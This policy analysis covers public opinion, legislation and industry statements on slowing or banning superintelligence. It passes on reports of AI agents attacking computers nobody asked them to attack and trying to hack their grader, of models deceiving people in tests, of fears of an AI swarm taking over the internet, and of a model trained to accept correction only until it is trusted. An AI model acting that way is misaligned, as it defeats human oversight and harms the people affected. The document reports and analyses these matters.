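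The biggest difficulty is that people can mean different things when they say that AI will arrive. Someone may expect superhuman AI because they think the government will fail to stop it, and be angry about that. About half of the respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, which sounds more like a complaint than a belief that AI is inevitable. To measure belief in inevitability, a survey would have to ask whether AI would still arrive if governments tried hard to prevent it.

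Other polls also find support for restraint. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the 2026 YouGov poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly (71% had said so in response to a similar question earlier that May) and 1% said too slowly. In the same YouGov poll, 54% accepted a statement by Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did. At least 19% must therefore have held both views, so people can see AI as part of a familiar historical pattern and still think it is advancing too quickly.

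Changes in attitudes over time support the same conclusion. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report on the AIMS survey, which asked Americans about AI in 2021 and 2023. Over that period, people came to expect sentient AI sooner and became more opposed to building it. In 2023, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, and 69% supported banning it, while 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. If people were rationalising AI because it seemed closer, opposition should have fallen. But ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it could have raised people's fears enough to hide a smaller effect of rationalisation.

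In 2023, AIMS also tested two wordings of a question about pausing AI development. Support for a pause was 69.1% when the question gave supporters' arguments and 65.9% when it gave critics' views. If each version went to half of the 1,099 people in that part of the survey, the three-point gap could easily be chance. The two wordings also didn't differ on whether AI was inevitable.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 2023 survey to examine what predicts support for regulation. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted government more were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Any study of belief in inevitability would have to account for these differences, because a person who trusts AI companies may believe their forecasts and also see little need for laws, without either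 belief causing the other.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, though the gap was small and uncertain in China. The preference for safety was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. Kay's theory predicts that these people would rationalise AI the most, but if they are rationalising it, that hasn't made them want less caution than everyone else.

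Rivalry may have more effect on the kind of regulation people want. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This could make it harder to win public support for a treaty in China and the United States, the two countries whose signatures matter most.

### The missing experiment

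None of these surveys told some people that AI was inevitable and others that it was not, and then compared their support for a law. Researchers need an experiment of this kind to find out whether the belief itself changes that support, and Lundgren and Tallberg have shown that a large enough one is practical.

Participants would read a short article about superintelligence. In one version, it will certainly arrive whatever governments do. In another, it is very likely to arrive, and in a third, its arrival depends on what governments decide. The "very likely" version is necessary because Laurin and her colleagues found that certain and nearly certain changes had opposite effects. Each forecast would appear in two articles, one describing AI as the next stage of evolution and the other calling it a new technology, for six articles in all. Researchers could then separate the effect of the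 forecast from that of the evolutionary language. More articles could add that the successor would be better than humanity.

Participants would then say how much they support a two-year delay, mandatory safety rules and a permanent ban, because belief in inevitability might affect support for each differently. They would also rate how good or bad superintelligence would be, and whether each law would work if it passed. Researchers would need both ratings to tell rationalisation from resignation. The table shows what each response to the "certain" article would look like, compared with the article that leaves the outcome open.

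| | Superintelligence seems | A ban seems | Support for a ban | Support for safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Better | About as workable | Falls | Falls |
| Resignation | Just as bad | Less workable | Falls | Holds up or rises |
| Reactance | Worse | About as workable | Rises | Rises |

The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose that 64% support a ban after reading that the outcome is open, and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 59%. By the usual standards, which accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect, the number of people who must read each forecast is:

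7.84 × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.05² ≈ 1,480

Testing three forecasts would therefore require about 4,500 people. A study the size of the speed-limit experiment would almost certainly miss a five-point effect, though an effect of that size could decide a close referendum, as it would have in Austria.

Many participants will doubt an article that calls superintelligence certain, so the researchers would have to ask how likely they think it is after reading. The researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards that nobody knows whether the forecast is true. The effect of one article may fade within days, whereas people who work in technology hear the same claim for years. A second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasted. It would also help to measure behaviour, such as whether participants give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for or against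 AI regulation.

The most useful participants might be legislators, their advisers or the staff of AI companies. Most ordinary voters already want more regulation than they have, so a small change in these groups' views could matter more. These groups also hear the inevitability claim most often, but they are much harder to recruit in the thousands.

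## What reasons governments and companies give for slowing AI or not

Legislators and company staff seldom take part in experiments, but they leave memos, speeches and bills. These records can show whether people in power repeat the successor claim or the inevitability claim, and what they do afterwards. The records are weaker evidence of motive, since people don't always write down why they acted.

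The best close study of this kind has nothing to do with superintelligence. It concerns drones that delivered coffee in Australia.

### Delivery drones in Canberra

In July 2018, Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began flying drinks, snacks and small household goods to homes in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra. Only 164 of the suburb's roughly 4,000 residents could place orders. *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) traces how the government of the Australian Capital Territory handled the trial, relying heavily on 1,119 pages of official documents that residents had obtained through freedom of information requests.

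Six months before the trial, officials drew up a list of fifteen risks, including noise, loss of privacy and harm to wildlife. They made the territory solely responsible for six and jointly responsible with the federal government for the other nine. In February 2018 the territory's government wanted a "comprehensive regulatory framework", but by August, one month into the trial, it was planning a "light touch legislative framework". In February 2019 it suggested to an inquiry by the territory's parliament that it had no regulatory role beyond licensing public land to Wing.

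Officials also took Wing's word on matters they could have checked. They used Wing's own measurements of drone noise and an economic forecast that Wing had commissioned. Wing also hired a consultant to study the effect on wildlife, and the territory's ecologists concluded that this research was not enough to support the trial without further safeguards. The government told the inquiry about the research but left out its ecologists' conclusion.

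Zenz and Powles blame three kinds of story that Wing told and officials repeated. In stories of necessity, drones are coming and a city must accept them or fall behind. In stories of desire, drones bring growth and prestige. In stories of presumption, drones have already arrived, and all that remains is to decide how to manage them. Wing told this third kind when it said the question was "not if drones will be a part of our future".

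The inevitability claim appears clearly only in the stories of presumption, and Zenz and Powles acknowledge that nobody said outright that drones were inevitable. The memos they quote focus on investment and the territory's reputation for innovation. An official who wants a company's money has a reason to regulate it lightly even if the government could easily keep it out. Canberra was also proud that Wing had selected it, which makes sense only if Wing could have gone elsewhere. So the documents are good evidence that a government gave up its plans to regulate while repeating a company's account of the future, but weaker evidence that it did so because it believed drones were inevitable.

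Within a month of the first drone deliveries, some residents had formed Bonython Against Drones, whose committee included a retired expert in aviation law and a former public servant. They knocked on doors and collected 1,043 signatures, equal to about a quarter of the suburb's population. They reported that 80% of the people they spoke to opposed the trial, while Wing said that only 40% of the feedback it received was negative. Neither figure comes from a neutral poll, since campaigners gathered the first and the second covers only people who contacted the company.

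At the inquiry, the chair asked whether residents would accept drones that were quiet, safe and covered by privacy law. Nev Sheather, who led the group, said no, because he expected Wing to fly so many more drones that the extra flights would cancel out any reduction in noise. The chair had asked how to steer the technology, and Sheather reopened the option of refusing it.

The campaign led to the inquiry, which made only modest recommendations. The residents achieved more with a legal argument, which showed that the federal infrastructure department had wrongly treated drones as exempt from its aircraft noise rules. The department then changed its position.

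Wing ended the Bonython trial a few weeks early, but in April 2019, while the inquiry was still under way, it started a commercial service in another part of Canberra. It left in August 2023, saying that it now operated from large shopping centres and had not found a suitable one there. By then its biggest operation was in Logan, a Queensland city where it had met little organised resistance.

Zenz and Powles conclude that the residents' resistance "falsifies the logic of inevitability". That seems too strong, because Wing gave a commercial reason for leaving Canberra and kept operating elsewhere. But the city has managed without delivery drones that its government had treated as part of the future, and residents got the noise rules changed even though officials said little could be done.

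### How policy documents describe AI

Studies of AI policy documents make similar claims on weaker evidence. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared three European Union texts: ethics guidelines written by an expert group in 2019, the AI Act of 2024, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. They coded each text for features such as the future it describes, who it says is responsible for safety, and whether it presents AI as a problem or a solution.

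Oleart and Flores Moleón found that the later texts were more technical and closer to the industry's concerns. The earlier ethics guidelines had discussed the environment and called for wide public involvement. Under the code of practice, companies write their own safety frameworks, define which risks are acceptable, and document their practices for the EU's AI Office. The two researchers conclude that the EU treats AI as "inevitable" and generally good, which is the decoy that Vertesi and colleagues describe.

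But the quoted passages mostly praise AI's benefits or explain how to manage its risks. None of them says that AI will arrive whatever Europe does. The argument rests largely on omissions, such as the AI Act's failure to mention the workers who label training data. Omissions matter, because a law that never mentions the option of doing without a technology makes that option easier to forget. Yet the AI Act also bans some uses, including the scoring of citizens by their social behaviour, which suggests that legislators thought those uses could be stopped.

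Rivalry is easier to find in the documents. The European Commission's 2025 plan for an "AI Continent" describes a race in which Europe risks falling behind the United States and China. That November the Commission proposed loosening parts of the AI Act. Many critics called this a betrayal of Europe's earlier policy, but Oleart and Flores Moleón think it continued the approach they had found in the older texts.

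The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, described the same change in the United States in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, arguing that the idea of an AI race had made regulation look like a barrier to innovation and national strength. Official statements from the period support this. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order entitled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The next month Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance was warning that America could lose that future, so he was not quite presenting it as inevitable.

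### Rivalry, growth, unworkability and succession

Four reasons for leaving AI alone come up in the debates of 2025 and 2026, though politicians have used only three of them.

Rivalry with China is the most prominent reason given for not slowing AI. The Associated Press reported that Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026. Eight days later, at the United Nations, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he prefers the word "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His tone had softened a little by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign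 leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's argument is almost the opposite of the successor claim. He describes superintelligence as a prize that will make its owner powerful, whereas Sutton and Davis expect the AI itself to hold the power. If Trump came to agree with them, he would have less reason to race to build it.

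His government has also worked with China more than his speeches suggest. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the week of the United Nations speech, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Chinese officials don't talk about succession either. *AI Bill* (2026), a short article in the British culture magazine Stanisland, quotes Xi as believing that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who complained of "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" after an American AI executive called for a slowdown.

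The second reason is economic growth. It was the main one in Canberra and appears throughout the AI Act, which promises economic benefits across every industry. In America it has become harder to ignore as investment has risen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. A politician who slows AI now risks lowering the value of voters' pensions, which is a simple example of what Hughes called technological momentum.

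The argument that limits on AI are unworkable takes several forms. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he objected that companies would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of rules. That objection supports a single national law at least as much as it supports having no law. Others say that a country can't usefully pause alone, which repeats the argument from rivalry. A third group say that AI is too complex for anyone to control. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how organisations avoid responsibility for AI, treats this claim as an excuse, because people who call a system ungovernable are also giving a reason not to hold them accountable for it. The study separates such excuses from commercial pressure. One researcher told its interviewers that start-ups "do not really care" about accountability because people mostly watch the large companies, an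 explanation that doesn't depend on any theory about the future.

No official quoted in these speeches, bills and documents says that AI should go unregulated because it is humanity's successor. Some may still believe it. These sources are a small selection of what officials have said, and a politician who held the view would have good reason to keep quiet, since it amounts to telling voters that something better should replace them. But the successor claim has little visible part in the public case against regulation. Officials can already cite rivalry and growth, which most voters find respectable reasons.

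### Two bills to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports a penalty of up to 20 years in prison, similar to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

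The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions. This is sensible, since a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But existing models already deceive people in some tests, and many programs change their own settings. The new department would have to decide how much deception is too much, and a strict limit could ban most of the current industry as well as the future technology the bill is aimed at.

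Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. To address this, the bill would have the new department work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause wouldn't depend on their success, so the objection still stands. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

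A simpler bill in Britain would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek a global treaty while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

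The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November.

Ministers have not rejected regulation in general. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, says the government wants to lead on the subject but can't agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. A parliamentary committee that Sobel chairs has asked for something broader than his own bill, with a single AI regulator that has enforcement powers and rules for the whole chain of companies that build and use AI (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). In November the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first Commons debate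 on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake argued that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can", which assumes that the technology is coming and that people can still do something about it.

### Companies that ask for limits

AI companies have asked for limits too. In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The same week, OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for compulsory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons,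 loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

Two days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are laws about what may leave the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that summer said that it created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the withdrawal and argues that America now has a licensing system in practice.

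The withdrawal is direct evidence that a state can halt an AI system after its release, even a state whose president talks constantly about winning the race. The government used an existing law meant for dealing with foreign rivals. But Anthropic could switch the models off because they ran on computers it controlled, and it could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. The halt also lasted only 19 days, and taking a product off sale doesn't stop a company from training the next one. The case therefore supports steering AI much better than it supports refusing it.

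In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some OpenAI researchers wanted more, including Leo Gao, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

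In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, so it might advance faster than people could understand it. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

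Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they can watch how it trains its models, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

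In November, Amodei proposed principles for a law, including audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

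The table compares his plan with the two bills.

| | Slow | Steer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI until rules exist | Approval of plans and releases | Ban superintelligence |
| Sobel | Nothing | Nothing | Ban superintelligence in Britain |
| Amodei | Limit the rate of progress | Testing, audits and resident evaluators | Nothing for now |

Amodei accepts part of the inevitability claim. In a January essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised, he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He uses inevitability to argue against refusing the technology, but he still wants to slow and steer it. He keeps asking for laws because he thinks the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

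His distinction between slowing and pausing is harder to defend. Evaluators who can confirm that a company is going slowly could also confirm that it has stopped for six months. The real difference is that America can slow down without losing its lead over China, while a long pause would use up that lead. This doesn't rule out a short pause.

Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, objects to who is proposing a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. A limit that applied equally to all of them could keep the leaders in front. This is a good reason for legislators to set the limits themselves,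 though it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

### The dispute over handover

In November 2026 a different worry about Anthropic and its rivals became public: some of the people building AI expect to put it in charge. Teslo published her essay on this handover on the 11th. She discussed the laboratory employee who thought superintelligence was unstoppable, and also *AI 2040*, a proposal by well-known members of the AI safety community, which she treated as the most concrete account of how handover might happen. She asked how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

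Two weeks later, on 25 November, Axios reported a dispute among AI leaders over whether people should step aside for what it called a "utopia ruled by god in a box", a vision it attributed to Anthropic (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Axios had reported that some people inside the company believed a sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

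Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

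Amodei's denial does not settle the matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his own earlier remarks. He was also answering for himself, so his denial is compatible with the report that some of his staff think otherwise. But the headline about an "Anthropic vision" may overstate the case, because what some employees believe is not necessarily what the company plans. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic, so they had something to gain from the comparison.

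Supporters of handover want AI to run the world for people's benefit, while successionists may accept human extinction if the successor is good enough. That gives supporters of handover, such as Scott Alexander, a reason to slow and steer AI before handing over control. Persuading the public to accept replacement would also be far harder, which may be why the argument in November was about handover.

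But a handover would end human government just as surely if nobody could reverse it. Elected governments already let central banks set interest rates, and most people don't regard this as surrender, because a legislature can take the power back. Teslo fears an arrangement that no legislature could undo.

Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern people from letting it do more of their work. The distinction is clear in principle, but Castro observes that the industry is finding the two harder to separate. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code by September. People there can still overrule it, but the more they depend on its work, the harder that becomes. A society could lose control this way without ever voting to give it up, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen.

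### A few builders, or a public reaction

Even if officials don't cite succession, the belief could affect policy through a few people who build AI, or by frightening everyone else into supporting stricter laws.

Successionist beliefs may matter because of where the people who hold them work. Lanier thinks the few successionists he knows of are influential, and Teslo and Axios both found people inside AI companies who expect AI to rule. Such people make decisions that no law yet covers, and a few of those decisions could matter more than a speech at the United Nations. For example, an engineer who expects a handover might train a model to accept correction only until its makers trust it, while a colleague who rejects a handover would want it to accept correction permanently.

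No published evidence links the belief that AI is humanity's evolutionary successor to an actual decision about whether to slow AI. The company at the centre of the November dispute had spent months asking for a slowdown, and its chief executive justifies building AI by citing its medical benefits and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. Researchers could trace the change of mind by the government in Canberra because the law required it to release its memos. AI companies don't have to release theirs, so outsiders mostly rely on interviews and leaks, though a legislature could demand the documents.

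The best-known example of the second reading is the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. Its name suggests that its organisers saw humanity as one side of the argument. Sanders spoke there on 15 September 2026, eight days before he and Casar published their bill.

Sanders had announced the bill before the conference, so the sequence is less suggestive than it seems. The reasons he gave reporters were catastrophe, threats to democracy and finance, and company leaders who seemed to be losing control of their products. The reason given in the British letter was security. People would have these fears about what AI might do even if nobody had ever praised a machine successor. Both bills came before Musk's October remark about the bootloader, Teslo's essay and the Axios report, so none of those can have prompted them. Older statements, such as Page's or Sutton's, might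 have contributed.

The events of November are better evidence of a reaction. When handover became a public controversy, the heads of AI at several competing companies supported human control, and Amodei committed himself to democratic authority over AI. Campaigners can now quote these promises when a company opposes a law. But the promises were easy to make, and no legislature has yet written them into law.

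The two readings call for different responses. If the public is already hostile to the idea of a successor, campaigners gain by drawing attention to it. If the belief instead influences the choices of a few engineers without the public noticing, publicity may only lead them to hide it, and inspectors would have to examine how companies train their models to accept or resist correction.
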